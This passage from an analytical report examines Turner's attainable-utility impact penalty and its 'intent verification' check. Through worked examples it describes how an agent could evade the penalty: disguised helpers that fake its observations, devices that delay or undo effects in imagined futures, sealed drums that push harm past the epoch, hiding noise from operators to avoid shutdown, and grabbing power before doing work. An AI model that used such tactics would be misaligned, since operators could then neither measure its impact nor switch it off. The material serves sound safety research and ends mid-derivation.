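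The loss may be smaller in practice than it sounds. Turner expected designers of near-term systems to supply relevant auxiliary goals, such as cleaning and stacking pallets for a factory robot. For advanced agents, he hoped a random set would be enough. Armstrong's argument counts against that hope if the random goals concern only observations, because a penalty based on such goals does not change when the helper appears.

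### Applying the check

Instead of adopting Armstrong's repair, Turner replied that the plan was the observational wireheading he had already listed. He said intent verification seemed to prevent it, because setting up such a device would involve many actions that do nothing for the main goal.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. It can assemble a helper in two steps, and the helper then adds 0.1 to the main goal in each remaining step. Equipping the helper to control the agent's observations takes one more step. The agent can reach 0.8 if it starts assembling at once, but only 0.7 if it idles for a step first, so the assembly steps pass the step test.

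Fitting the equipment fails intent verification no matter when the agent does it. If the agent builds the equipment first, it delays the helper by one step and can reach 0.7, the same as after idling. If it waits until the helper is running, it can reach 0.8 whether it fits the equipment or idles. Neither option improves on idling, so fitting the equipment incurs the penalty of 1.01. The agent could still build a helper without the disguise, but that would greatly increase its power, so the ordinary impact penalty has to prevent it.

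This verdict holds only if the disguise is a separate action. In Armstrong's construction, the agent creates both the helper and the disguise in a single action available only on the first turn. That action makes the main goal far more attainable than inaction does, so it easily passes the step test.

For coarse actions like this one, Turner relied on the greedy version. He argued that taking over the world directly would serve the main goal better than taking it over while also spending resources on a disguise. The hypothetical values below illustrate his reasoning and assume that both kinds of takeover are possible only on the first turn.

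| First action | $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ | Scaled penalty before the check | Step test | Greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | Exempt | Allowed |
| Create the disguised helper | 0.90 | 0.05 | Passes | Rejected |
| Take over directly | 0.95 | 5 | Passes | Allowed |

With the step test, the disguised helper scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the agent creates it. With the greedy version, the helper's score falls to 0.90 − 1.01 = −0.11. The direct takeover scores 0.95 − 5 = −4.05. Both scores are negative, so the agent does nothing.

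The greedy version rejects the disguised helper only if the direct route is available and strictly better. If the agent has no way to take over without the disguise, the disguised helper may be its best action, and the greedy version then allows it. It also allows the disguised helper if both routes achieve the goal completely, since they then tie at 1. A version that allowed actions within 0.1 of the best would allow the disguised helper even with the values in the table.

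Turner thought that working with such coarse actions "doesn't make much sense" and called the step test the more useful version. His answer to Armstrong therefore rests mostly on dividing behaviour finely enough. How finely designers can divide it depends on what the agent has to work with. If the agent writes its helper's program line by line, the step test checks each line and may catch those that serve only the disguise. If the agent finds a finished program and starts it with one command, the test checks only that command, which may pass.

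Even with fine steps, the verdict depends on an accurate model. Armstrong also objected that harmless, useful plans contain steps that set back the main goal, so the check could not tell them apart from wireheading. Turner disagreed, and said that no plan proposed so far had got around the check.

However accurate the check is, it has to catch the device while the agent is setting it up. Once the device is running, the agent only needs to take the null action, which is always exempt from the check.

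## Effects offset in advance or postponed

Armstrong's helper changes the world and hides the change from the agent's observations. An agent could also avoid the penalty without interfering with its observations. It might set up something that cancels an effect later, delay the effect until after the epoch ends, or keep people from reacting to its work. Turner expected intent verification to stop these tactics too.

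### The vase on the conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a vase that is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designers want it to do this and then stay put. But if the penalty compares the world at each step with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, it penalizes the agent at every remaining step for the intact vase, which would otherwise soon have broken. Once the agent has collected the reward, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

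Krakovna and colleagues produced this offsetting after the fact in a grid world with a reward of 50 and episodes of 20 steps. With this comparison, every penalty that penalized gains in ability as well as losses led the agent to put the vase back in danger. They also tried penalties that compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. Such a penalty penalizes the rescue only once, when the agent lifts the vase, and agents trained with it left the vase in safety.

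Turner's penalty also works step by step, and because no action's penalty can be negative, cleaning up cannot lower the total. If $P_k$ is the penalty for the agent's $k$-th action and $S_n$ is the total after $n$ actions, then

$$S_{n+1}=S_n+P_{n+1}\ge S_n.$$

If rescuing the vase costs 0.1 and putting it back costs 0.1, an agent that does both pays 0.2.

The proof compares a plan with the same plan plus one more action at the end. It does not cover an action added at the beginning, which can change what the agent pays later. For a preparatory action $b$ and a later action $a$, it is quite possible that

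$$P(b)+P(a\mid b)<P(a),$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the penalty for $a$ once the agent has done $b$. This is offsetting in advance. Turner's example is a machine that takes the vase off the belt at the press of a button and then puts it back. The agent collects its reward, and by the end of the plan the vase is as broken as if nobody had pressed the button.

Building the machine fails the step test if the agent can lift the vase by hand, because building it then brings the reward no closer than idling does. If the vase is out of reach, the machine may be the only way to get the reward, and building its arm passes. The test can then catch only the addition of the part that returns the vase, and only if the agent adds that part in a separate step.

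Turner was less sure where offsetting begins. Some people had suggested to him that a cancer cure would count as offsetting if it also killed the patients when they would have died anyway. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the later effects of an action. He also asked how an agent could build a self-driving car to take Bob to work if the penalty did treat those effects separately, since each of the car's movements would count by itself. The step test avoids the question because it checks only whether an action makes the main goal more attainable.

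### A device that delays the agent

In the comments on Turner's post, a user called ofer looked for a way to make a large plan appear harmless at every step. Suppose the agent can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and that pursuing any of the auxiliary goals would also begin with seizing control. Each step of the plan then brings every auxiliary goal one step closer, and the penalty counts each of these gains.

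Before starting, the agent builds a device that watches it for the next 100 steps. If the agent takes the null action at least once in that time, the device does nothing. Otherwise, the device delays the agent by one step at the end. The table shows how long the agent needs to seize control, counting from the start of the plan.

| | If the agent works at this step | If the agent idles at this step | Difference |
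|---|---|---|---|
| Without the device | 100 steps | 101 steps | 1 step |
| With the device | 101 steps | 101 steps | None |

While the device is running, idling for a step does not set the agent back, because it would lose a step anyway. It can attain the same utilities after working as after idling, so the immediate penalty is zero at all 100 steps. The agent then seizes control one step late.

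Turner replied that the long-term penalty would still register the plan, because it is computed as if the agent does nothing after each action. The first null action satisfies the device, so no delay follows, and an agent that has completed 60 steps is still one step closer to control than one that has completed 59. Ofer accepted this.

Turner's other reply was that intent verification forbids building the device. An agent that spends its first step building it seizes control at step 102, while one that idles for that step and then starts the plan seizes control at step 101. Building is therefore strictly worse than idling for any main goal that benefits from early control. The verdict is unusually clear because the device does nothing except delay the agent. It could pass verification only as part of a coarse action that also included something useful.

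The step test would also reject the 100 steps that follow. The main goal is one of the goals in Turner's idealized auxiliary set, so working and idling would be equally good for it too, and a tie fails. Turner noticed this and also saw a way around it: the device could impose the delay with a probability of only 99%. Each step of work would then bring control closer by 0.01 steps on average, which is enough to pass. If $p$ is the probability of the delay and $c$ is the normal penalty for one step towards control, the immediate penalties add up to

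$$\bigl[100(1-p)+p\bigr]\,c.$$

The final $p$ is the penalty for building the device, which sets back every goal by $p$ steps on average. With $p=0.99$, the total is $1.99c$, compared with $100c$ without the device. So a perfect disguise would fail the step test 100 times, while a slightly imperfect one would fail only once, when the agent builds it.

### A device that undoes everything

To deal with the long-term penalty, ofer added a clean-up device. It monitors the agent and, if the agent goes idle for the rest of the epoch, starts undoing everything the agent has done since building it. The real agent never goes idle, so the device never has to clean anything up. But the long-term penalty depends on imagined futures in which the agent does go idle, and in all of them the device cleans up, so the penalty counts only what the device could not undo. Together with the delaying device, this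 would let the plan evade both parts of Turner's penalty.

Turner objected that nobody could assume "a robot that turns back time for no energy cost". Making a paperclip and then destroying it uses more energy than only making it, so the clean-up would be a further impact. Ofer answered that the device could offset the energy it spent by saving energy that people would otherwise waste before the end of the epoch.

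The formula gives Turner's objection some force. At each step, the agent compares two futures, and the device cleans up in both. They differ only in the additional cost of undoing one more action. If $E_k$ is the cost of undoing the first $k$ actions, measured as a loss of attainable utility, and it grows with each action, then the long-term penalties for a plan of $n$ actions add up to

$$(E_1-E_0)+(E_2-E_1)+\cdots+(E_n-E_{n-1})=E_n-E_0.$$

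This is the energy needed to undo the whole plan. But a large effect can take little energy to undo. An agent that had taken over every power station in a country could undo this by handing back the controls. The penalty may therefore be small even without the energy savings that ofer proposed.

Turner also argued that a device able to reverse such a plan would be useful for almost any goal, so building it would carry a large penalty. Ofer suggested the device could destroy itself if the agent tried to use it for anything else, even during construction. Turner found it implausible that a half-built device could already contain its full specification. Ofer thought a capable agent might copy itself and give the copy a different goal, which would make the device a second agent.

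Turner and Ofer also disagreed about smaller setbacks. Turner pointed out that building the device delays nearly every other goal by a step. Ofer replied that ordinary work does the same, for example when a paperclip robot moves its arm one centimetre to the left. Turner answered that the impact unit accounts for how much delay is normal. A one-step delay is normal in a grid world where every action is a move, but making a paperclip in the real world does not usually set back every other plan by a whole step, so an action that did so would count as many units. Ofer still saw no reason why a single action spent on the device should waste more than one spent on paperclips.

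Turner's main defence was again the step test. If the clean-up device has no other use, the steps spent on it do nothing for the main goal, so they fail the test. A general-purpose robot, however, could also make paperclips, so the agent could pass the test while building one. The test would then have to catch the instruction to clean up, but even this instruction could be useful to an ordinary maximizer, as a backup is useful to someone who might make a mistake. Ofer did not dispute that the check blocks useless steps, but thought it would block too much useful work to be relied on.

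The clean-up device depends on the assumption that the agent goes idle after each action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticize this assumption for a different reason. An agent considering a jump would have to imagine jumping and then doing nothing about its landing. They suggest that the imagined agent could instead continue with its current policy. If the agent compared this future with one in which it stopped, the clean-up device would operate only in the second, and the takeover would show up as a difference between them. However, the agent might then be penalized for the rest of its plan again at every step.

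### Effects that arrive after the epoch

Turner uses the term "impact shunting" for delaying an effect until the penalty no longer covers it. Suppose a paperclip factory produces toxic sludge. If the agent pours the sludge into a river, every goal that requires clean water becomes less attainable, and the penalty includes that change. Now suppose the epoch lasts 100 years and attainable utilities cover another 100 years after it. If the agent instead seals the sludge in drums that will rust through in 250 years, the penalty may not include any of the effects of the leak.

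An action that only seals drums makes no paperclips, so it fails the step test. But if the sludge is blocking the machines, the agent has to move it somewhere. Pouring it into the river and putting it in drums might keep the factory running equally well, and both would then pass by the same margin. The step test compares each action with idling, not with the other, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the drums whether they last 250 years or forever. The greedy version doesn't help, because it allows both of two equally good actions.

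The agent can also postpone an effect by waiting. One flaw Turner listed is that the penalty covers less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, which might lead agents to put off impactful actions. Waiting is the null action, so it is exempt from the check.

The step test can force an agent to wait. In the paint bucket example, suppose the main goal is for the square to be painted by the end of the epoch. Painting now gives the goal a value of 1, but so does idling, because the agent can still paint later. Painting therefore fails the step test at every step except the last, when the penalty covers the shortest stretch of the future. If the agent had a small chance of breaking down in the meantime, painting now would be strictly better, so the outcome could depend on a risk the designers never thought about.

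Turner suggested that operators could commit to switching off any agent that did nothing for a long time and then resumed work, but he was unsure how far to trust this. He expected that making the epoch endless would not solve the problem, because the long-term impact unit would shrink towards zero and stop the agent from acting at all.

Krakovna and colleagues removed the cut-off date instead. Their penalty for a delayed effect takes into account all later steps, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ at each one. If a permanent change of size $v$ begins after a delay of $D$ steps, it contributes

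$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=D}^{\infty}\gamma^k v=\gamma^D v.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a delay of 100 steps reduces the contribution to about 37% of its full size, and a delay of 500 steps to less than 1%. The agent no longer has a date to aim for, but it still gains by delaying, so the penalty would need something like the step test.

### Keeping people from reacting

If an action provokes people, the agent may be penalised for their response. Suppose a paperclip factory is so noisy that the neighbours would protest and the town would restrict all factories. The new rules would make many goals harder to achieve, which would increase the agent's penalty. The agent could reduce the penalty by preventing the neighbours from protesting, which Turner calls clinginess, or by hiding the noise from them, which he calls concealment.

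Some penalties make an agent clingy even when nobody is reacting to it. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. Turner's penalty compares acting with idling, and the person eats the sushi in either case, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to take it. Turner relied on intent verification to handle the remaining cause of clinginess, which is reactions to the agent's own plans.

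Whether an action that offsets an effect in advance can pass intent verification depends on how people's reaction to that effect would change the agent's progress toward its main goal. Suppose the agent has ten steps left, can make one paperclip per step, and gains 0.1 for each. Soundproofing the factory takes one step. If the neighbours would protest without slowing production, the agent can still make nine paperclips, worth 0.9, whether it spends that step soundproofing or idling. Soundproofing therefore fails the step test because it does no more for the goal than idling.

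Now suppose the operators would switch the agent off after five steps if they heard the noise. If the agent soundproofs immediately, it can again make nine paperclips, for a value of 0.9. If it idles first, the best it can do is soundproof at the next step and make eight, for a value of 0.8. Soundproofing immediately has the higher value, so it passes the check. The check therefore rejects concealment when it only lowers the penalty, but approves it when the operators would have intervened.

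The impact penalty would then have to prevent the concealment. Turner expected the penalty to be large, because hiding from the operators changes the chance of a shutdown. But if the agent could hide just as well one step later, the immediate comparison might measure only the lost step, as it did in the off-switch experiment. The long-term comparison might not show much difference either, since an idle agent would make no noise for the operators to hear.

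The sushi world also contains a case that the step test cannot detect, because the tactic adds no steps. The route that pushes the sushi off the belt is exactly as long as the route that leaves it alone, so if reaching the goal sooner is better, every move along either route passes.

### Closing the door

Designers want an agent to offset some effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door of a house to go out to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it, which offsets an effect of its own earlier action.

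A step-by-step penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. When the agent opens it, it is penalized for the vase that would break if it did nothing further. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so walking away adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same comparison led agents to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

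Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent should be free to close the door again because opening it was only a means of getting to the store. The agent should leave the vase intact because the intact vase is a consequence of completing the task, and the reason someone wanted the task done. One proposed solution is to allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could encourage the agent to ignore side effects of the completed task, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that the agent would have a new reason to avoid being switched off.

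Neither Lindner and colleagues nor Turner applied intent verification to the door, so the following inference is this report's own. Suppose the agent is outside the open door, the store is two steps away, and each step before it arrives reduces the main goal's value by 0.1. If the agent sets off at once, the value is 0.8. If it first closes the door or idles for a step, the value is 0.7. Closing the door is no better than idling, so it fails the step test. This is a false rejection, because the test blocks an action that is harmless and useful.

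Turner's penalty would discourage the agent from closing the door even without the check. Suppose a change in the vase's fate has a scaled penalty of 0.2. The agent incurs 0.2 when it opens the door, because the vase would then break. If it closes the door, it incurs another 0.2, because the vase would then survive. A designer who cared enough about the vase could outweigh this second penalty with a small reward for a closed door. Because the check adds a penalty of 1.01, closing the door would pass only if that reward were part of the main goal, and designers would again have to list the things they want to protect.

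They could also treat "go out and close the door behind you" as a single action. It would bring the agent closer to the store than idling would, and the vase would survive either way, so it would pass with little penalty. However, an agent could also use coarse actions like this to bundle a useless device with useful work. Turner left open the related question of whether another formula could allow plans that have little impact as a whole but an impactful beginning, while keeping the agent safe to switch off halfway.

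For tasks with a definite goal state, Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave the goal state's effects in place but could undo any other effects of its actions. Designers might use such a graph to exempt closing the door from the step test. They would still have to keep the exemption from covering ofer's clean-up device, which would also undo what the agent did along the way. Closing the door protects a real vase, while the device operates only in the hypothetical futures the agent uses to calculate its penalty. The step test cannot distinguish the two, because neither makes the main goal more attainable than idling does.

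## Ordinary work that the check rejects

If the check only stops an agent from closing the front door behind it, the agent can still get to the store. But Ofer argued that the check would often block the trip too, because it would reject useful and safe actions at all but a few particular steps.

### Power first, paperclips later

The step test assumes that the agent will have no impact penalty from the next step onwards. For most goals, such an agent would start by gaining power, since money, machines and control over its surroundings help with almost anything. It would therefore drop modest work that does not help it gain power, such as making paperclips by hand, and a half-made paperclip would be worth nothing.

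Ofer first overstated this, writing that each action would have to help the main goal even if the agent then switched to an unrelated goal. Turner pointed out that the imagined future agent still pursues $u_A$, so making one paperclip now leads to one more paperclip by the end of the epoch. Ofer replied that this is true only for the step that finishes the paperclip.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left in its epoch. It could gain control of the local factories in 60 steps and then make 10 paperclips per step. Honest work, without that control, takes five steps per paperclip.

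| Next action | Best continuation without a penalty | Paperclips by the end | Step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Gain control, then produce for 39 steps | 390 | Exempt |
| Start an honest paperclip | Abandon it, gain control, produce for 39 steps | 390 | Fails |
| Start gaining control | Finish gaining control, produce for 40 steps | 400 | Passes |

If the agent finished making the paperclip by ordinary work before turning to the factories, it would have only 35 steps of production left and would end with 351 paperclips. So it abandons the unfinished paperclip, which makes the step it spent on that paperclip no better than an idle one.

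The second, third and fourth steps of honest work fail for the same reason. The fifth would pass, because with 96 steps left and a paperclip one step from completion, finishing it leads to 351 paperclips and idling leads to 350. But an agent that obeys the check never reaches the fifth step unless someone gives it a nearly finished paperclip.

More generally, suppose a job takes $k$ steps and yields $c$ paperclips, and the agent would make $r$ paperclips per step once it had control. Step $j$ of the job passes only if

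$$c>(k-j)\,r.$$

The right-hand side is what the agent loses by finishing the job before it pursues the factories. For the first step of a five-step job to pass, the job would have to yield more than 40 paperclips, and this job yields one.

The test compares honest work with one idle step followed by a takeover, and a small job rarely beats that. Turner saw no reason why useful plans should rarely pass, since there is often something more productive to do than nothing. That reason would apply if the test compared the work with doing nothing for the rest of the epoch.

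The first step towards control passes the check easily, so only the impact penalty can deter the agent from taking it. If the penalty succeeds, the agent idles for the first 40 steps. With 60 steps left, it would have no time to use control after gaining it, so ordinary work becomes the best continuation and every step of that work passes. The agent then makes 12 paperclips, instead of the 20 it would have made by working steadily from the start. In an epoch of 1,000 steps, it would still make 12, out of a possible 200.

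The check can reject honest work even when the agent thinks an attempt to gain control would probably fail. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, honest work passes at the start only if the agent puts its chance of success below about 5%, because 5% of 390 is roughly the 20 paperclips it could make honestly. Good security around the factories would therefore make the check more usable, as well as making a takeover less likely. A weak agent with no prospect of gaining power would have little trouble with the check, but it would also be the least likely to invent a way around the penalty.

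### Acts of restraint

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He said that any plan short of the best possible one for the main goal must contain individual actions that set the goal back, if we divide the plan finely enough. His example was a coffee-making robot that takes care not to crush a baby.

Suppose the coffee machine is three squares straight ahead, the baby is in between, and each time step before the robot arrives lowers the main goal's value by 0.1. Going straight ahead is worth 0.7, and idling first is worth 0.6. Stepping to one side to avoid the baby leaves the robot four squares from the machine, so the best it can then do is 0.5. The careful step fails the test because it is worth less than idling.

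Turner answered that people might shut the robot off if it did not avoid the baby. A collision would then ruin the goal, and the careful step would pass the check because going around the baby at once is worth 0.5, while going around after an idle step is worth 0.4. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby would then just be the best plan for making coffee. The check accepts care when carelessness would set back the agent's goal, and otherwise rejects it as a detour.

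Turner also pointed out that an action can fall short of the best one and still be better than doing nothing, as making a single paperclip is. Armstrong responded by imagining a machine that asks how many paperclips to make. The agent enters one, and the machine asks it to confirm that it doesn't need more. Confirming the order is a mistake in terms of paperclip production.

Whether the check accepts a modest order depends on what the agent could do next. If the agent can place a new order at every step, confirming takes one step, as idling does, and adds a paperclip, so it passes. If the machine accepts only one order per epoch, an agent that idles can still change the order to a million, but confirming gives up that chance, so the check rejects the modest order. The check allows small gains but rejects actions that permanently give up larger ones, even though a low-impact agent will often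 have to take such actions.

### Work that could wait

The problem with power arises when an agent can always do more toward its goal. Designers might avoid it by giving the agent a small task that it can finish, but the agent may then have time left over, which also causes false rejections, as it did with the paint bucket.

Suppose an epoch has ten steps and the task takes three. The main goal is worth 1 if the agent completes the task by the end of the epoch and 0 otherwise. The agent is certain that it can do the task at any time.

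| Step | Value if the agent starts now | Value if it idles now | Starting passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

At step 7 the agent can still idle once and finish on time. At step 8 it can't, so working becomes better than idling and passes the check, as do the task's remaining two steps. Turner's example uses a 100-year epoch, so an agent with a week's work would not start until the last week.

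A commenter on Turner's post asked whether the check would make an agent in a predictable environment wait until the last possible step. Turner first doubted that this held in general, but then agreed that it did for predictable environments, which he did not expect to be common. He added that an agent that wrongly believed it could safely wait would start work when it realized its mistake.

An agent that starts at step 8 may be too late, because it won't have time to finish if the task turns out to take four steps instead of three. A model that allowed for delays would avoid the problem, because starting early would then improve the odds of finishing. So Turner is probably right that real environments, where something can always go wrong, would rarely produce the extreme case.

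The penalty can make an agent wait even without the check. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a grid world in which the agent has to cross a dog's path without running it over. The agent waited until near the end of its plan to enter the path, because the penalty for each action is calculated as if the agent then stands still, and standing still in front of the dog would have had an impact.

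Designers can fairly easily discourage waiting by making the main goal worth slightly more the sooner the agent completes it. If each step of delay lowers the goal's value by 0.01, starting at step 1 is worth 0.01 more than idling, so it passes the check. This doesn't help the agent with the factories, because it already has a strong reason to hurry, and hurrying means seeking control.

### Whether designers could loosen the check

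Turner preferred a check that was too strict to one that was too lax, and argued that false rejections were the easier problem to fix. If the check already stopped bad behaviour, the harder part was done, and designers would only have to make it a little more lenient.

Ofer replied with the analogy of a filter that draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each action and accepts the action only if the number is greater than a threshold $x$. With $x=1$, the filter stops all bad behaviour, along with everything else. Lowering $x$ lets good and bad actions through at the same rate, so no setting is useful. Turner called this a strawman. Ofer apologized and explained that the two filters were not meant to be comparable. Ofer's point was that strictness alone is no evidence that a filter will work well when loosened, and that Turner still had to show that his filter could block the tricks while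 letting good actions through.

Another commenter agreed with ofer and said the analogy proved that a measure can rule out all harmful behaviour while the entire difficulty remains in making it lenient enough. The commenter granted that designers know more about AUP than about a random filter, but did not think it was obvious that they could loosen AUP enough for useful work without also allowing harmful behaviour.

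The simplest way to loosen the step test is to accept ties. In the factories example, the first step of honestly making a paperclip then passes, because acting and idling both lead to 390 paperclips. But if the agent could instead spend that step installing a device that lowers its measured penalty, it would have 99 steps left and still end up with 390 paperclips, so installing the device would pass too. Any rule that uses only the value after the action and the value after idling must treat the two actions alike. Among actions that tie with idling, the step test separates honest work from tricks no better than ofer's random filter does.

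Loosening the test could even let the trick device pass before the ordinary paperclip. If making the paperclip used up wire that the factories would later have needed, its value might fall to 389.9, while a device made from scrap would stay at 390.

Changing the assumed future would work better than moving the threshold. Suppose the agent had to assume a future with no penalty and no takeover. Starting a paperclip would then lead to 20 paperclips by the end, while idling or installing the device would lead to 19, so the test would classify all three actions correctly. However, the designers would first have to specify which actions count as a takeover. If they could do that reliably, they could forbid those actions directly and would have less need for an impact penalty.

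Turner's design also has a separate rule that forbids any action the agent expects to increase the impact unit. One critic expected this rule alone to reject about half of all actions, presumably because the unit is as likely to rise slightly as to fall slightly, and Turner called this a great point. If each step of a five-step job had an independent one-in-two chance of being allowed, and the agent had no substitute for any step, the rule would allow the whole job about once in 32 tries. The step test makes this worse because it requires dividing behaviour finely, which gives each job more steps.

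The same critic noticed that Turner's list of desired properties did not include usefulness. A penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy every property on the list except the requirement that the measure rest on a natural concept. Turner said he was thinking about adding a requirement. He had concentrated on allowing nothing bad, he said, and doubted that he had spent more than five minutes seriously considering how to relax AUP. He later said he wanted an impact measure to be easy to specify, to rate catastrophes as high impact, and to rate reasonable plans as low impact.

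The critic thought that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful things, but admitted having no proof. Krakovna, who took a similar view on AXRP, credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. Turner warned against such sweeping claims. He thought people easily conclude that something is impossible when they just don't see how to do it, and that such claims had held back work on impact measures before.

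Turner's most specific defence was that AUP could seemingly do every task in at least one way, so designers only had to increase the number of ways. This is true in a limited sense for the agent with the factories, which does make some paperclips at the end of the epoch, but it isn't true of every task. Suppose a job takes 80 steps of honest work, but only one step for an agent that controls the factories. Gaining control takes 60 steps, so the quick route takes 61.

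As long as the agent has more than 61 steps left, it can idle for one step and still finish the job by the quick route, which is to gain power first. Starting the honest work therefore gains nothing over idling, and the check rejects it. With 61 steps left, it is far too late to start the honest work, and the only action that passes the check is the first step towards gaining power. The penalty blocks that step, so the job never gets done. This can happen with any job that takes longer to do honestly than by gaining power first.

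### Following the best plan and stopping early

The greedy version of the check allows only inaction and the best actions for the main goal, so the agent follows the best plan until the penalty stops it. In his discussion with ofer, Turner also suggested that designers might get useful work out of this strict check by replaying the favourable first part of that plan over and over. He had in mind an opening in which the agent tries to please people by doing what they actually want.

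Ofer objected that if the best plan starts with an unsafe grab for power, the agent cannot follow it even briefly. Ofer also found it unclear how replaying would work. Turner sympathized with the first objection but thought it wasn't quite right. He suggested that perhaps the agent could take the first few steps and stop before any attempt to gain power was complete. He added that this might be false and that all of it was speculation.

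In the factory example, ofer is right. The best plan spends its first 60 steps gaining control of the factories, without making any paperclips. An agent that stopped after ten steps would be a sixth of the way to controlling the factories and would have no paperclips. Such a plan incurs penalties and achieves nothing, so it scores below zero and the agent would not start it.

Turner's idea works better if the agent needs people's goodwill before it can gain power. Suppose the operators will switch it off after 20 steps unless it has made four paperclips by then, and will not check again. The best plan is to make the four paperclips, spend the next 60 steps gaining control, and produce paperclips for the last 20, for a total of 204. If the agent idles at the start, it misses the deadline and ends with three paperclips. Making the first four paperclips easily passes either version of the check.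 The penalty then stops the agent when it turns to the factories, leaving the designers with four paperclips.

To get more, the operators would have to recreate the conditions that made the agent cooperate. Repeating the same movements would not be enough, because the wire would no longer be in the same place. They would have to set a new deadline every 20 steps, and the agent would do only as much as each deadline required. The good behaviour would then come from the operators' deadlines, which would not protect anything they forgot to include.

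A more direct way to stop early is to shorten the epoch. If it lasted 50 steps instead of 100, the agent could not gain control in time to benefit, and ordinary work would pass the check from the first step. Two such epochs would yield all 20 paperclips. But the agent's accumulated penalty resets with each epoch, so shorter epochs allow more total impact. They also make it easier for the agent to delay an effect until the penalty no longer covers it. The designers would also have to know how quickly the agent could gain power. If it found a way to do so in 30 steps, a takeover would again be the best continuation, and the check would again reject making paperclips.

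## Actions that help the goal and evade the penalty at once

The check can also make the opposite mistake and approve an action that evades the penalty, when the same action does something useful. Suppose an agent drives to a depot for wire and, on the way, arranges for the neighbours' complaints to get lost. The step test compares the whole errand with doing nothing, so the errand passes because it brings back wire.

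To put numbers on this, let the agent have 20 steps left, each worth 0.05 to the main goal if it spends the step on useful work. The errand takes ten steps and counts as one action. If $k$ of those steps go on the complaints, the errand passes when

$$1-0.05k>0.5,$$

because idling for ten steps would leave half the value. The errand therefore passes even if nine of its ten steps are evasion, by 0.55 to 0.50. The longer an action lasts, the more evasion it can contain, because the alternative is to idle for the same length of time.

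The greedy version rejects the errand if the agent wastes even one step. A near-greedy version with a tolerance of 0.1 allows two wasted steps, and the tolerance applies separately to each action, so the agent could waste two more on its next errand.

Splitting the errand into single steps would expose the evasion, but Turner said it was an open question whether sufficiently fine actions exist. Some choices also can't be split. For example, the agent might use a single keystroke to order its wire from a supplier that also ships a cover to muffle the operators' noise meter.

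### Help that comes only with the evasion

In a discussion with Turner, a commenter argued that the check would miss a plan designed to "smuggle in a tiny bit of helpfulness" if the agent could get that help only by carrying out the evasion. The commenter was thinking of a powerful helper that cancels its own side effects, but the objection applies to other devices too.

Turner first answered that, for an ordinary maximizer, the effort spent on limiting such a helper would be wasted. The commenter replied that one could equally describe the helper as doing one slightly useful thing beyond what inaction would achieve. Both descriptions fit the same outcome, so a check should not depend on which one we choose.

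Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can make ten paperclips per step, each worth 0.01. It could instead spend a step starting a sealed machine that strips wire from the town's telephone lines, makes one paperclip from it, and feeds the agent's sensors a picture of working telephones. The agent has no other way to reach that wire, and it can't remove the false picture. The table gives the value of the main goal after each action, first when the agent still has its own wire and then when it has used up its own wire after making 50 paperclips.

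| Situation | Make ten paperclips | Start the sealed machine | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire in stock | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Wire used up | Impossible | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Starting the sealed machine passes the step test in the first situation because one paperclip is better than none. It also passes in the second situation if this is the agent's last chance to start the machine. If the agent could start it later, starting it now would tie with idling, so it would fail the test until the last opportunity.

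Turner conceded that an evasive action might help the goal slightly, but thought it was "probably not as helpful as the most helpful action". This is true while the wire lasts, since 0.91 is well below 1.00. Once the wire has run out, the sealed machine is the most helpful action, so the greedy version allows it too. If the false picture keeps the measured penalty to 0.001, starting the machine scores 0.509 and doing nothing scores 0.50. The agent therefore starts the machine, gaining one paperclip while the town loses its telephones. The commenter had anticipated this, noting that the problem was worst after the agent had run out of other ways to improve the outcome.

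Turner's reply also brings back the greedy version's main drawback. Suppose the agent could make four paperclips per step by hand with little disturbance. This would be worth 0.94, and a rule that demanded the most helpful action would reject it. A threshold of 0.93 would allow the handwork and reject the first sealed machine, but it would also allow a sealed machine that made five paperclips, which would be worth 0.95. How much an action helps does not reliably show whether it also evades the penalty, and an agent that searches many plans can look for an evasive one that helps enough to pass.

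### Armstrong's three policies

Armstrong asked Turner to compare three ways an agent could pursue its main goal: maximize it without restriction, maximize it while honestly keeping the penalty low, or maximize it while a disguised helper did the damage. Armstrong wanted to know how the check would tell the second from the third.

He argued that it couldn't, because dividing any limited policy finely enough, honest or not, reveals steps that set back the goal, such as budgeting only enough energy for a single paperclip. He also paired the paperclip machine's request for confirmation with the question of whether the agent was sure it did not want the machine to wirehead it to avoid the penalty. He admitted that the two examples seemed "a bit silly" but maintained that if a policy had no obvious step of this kind, one could describe an equivalent policy and environment that did.

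Turner held that a step can be worse than the best one and still be better than doing nothing, and he expected there to be gentle plans in which every small step passes the check. He said it was an open question how far this holds, and he invited suggestions for relaxing the check.

Some algebra shows where each of them is right. Let $V(h)$ be the highest value of the main goal that the agent can still reach after history $h$, and let the loss from an action be

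$$L(a)=V(h)-Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha).$$

In a world without chance, the losses along a plan add up to the plan's total shortfall:

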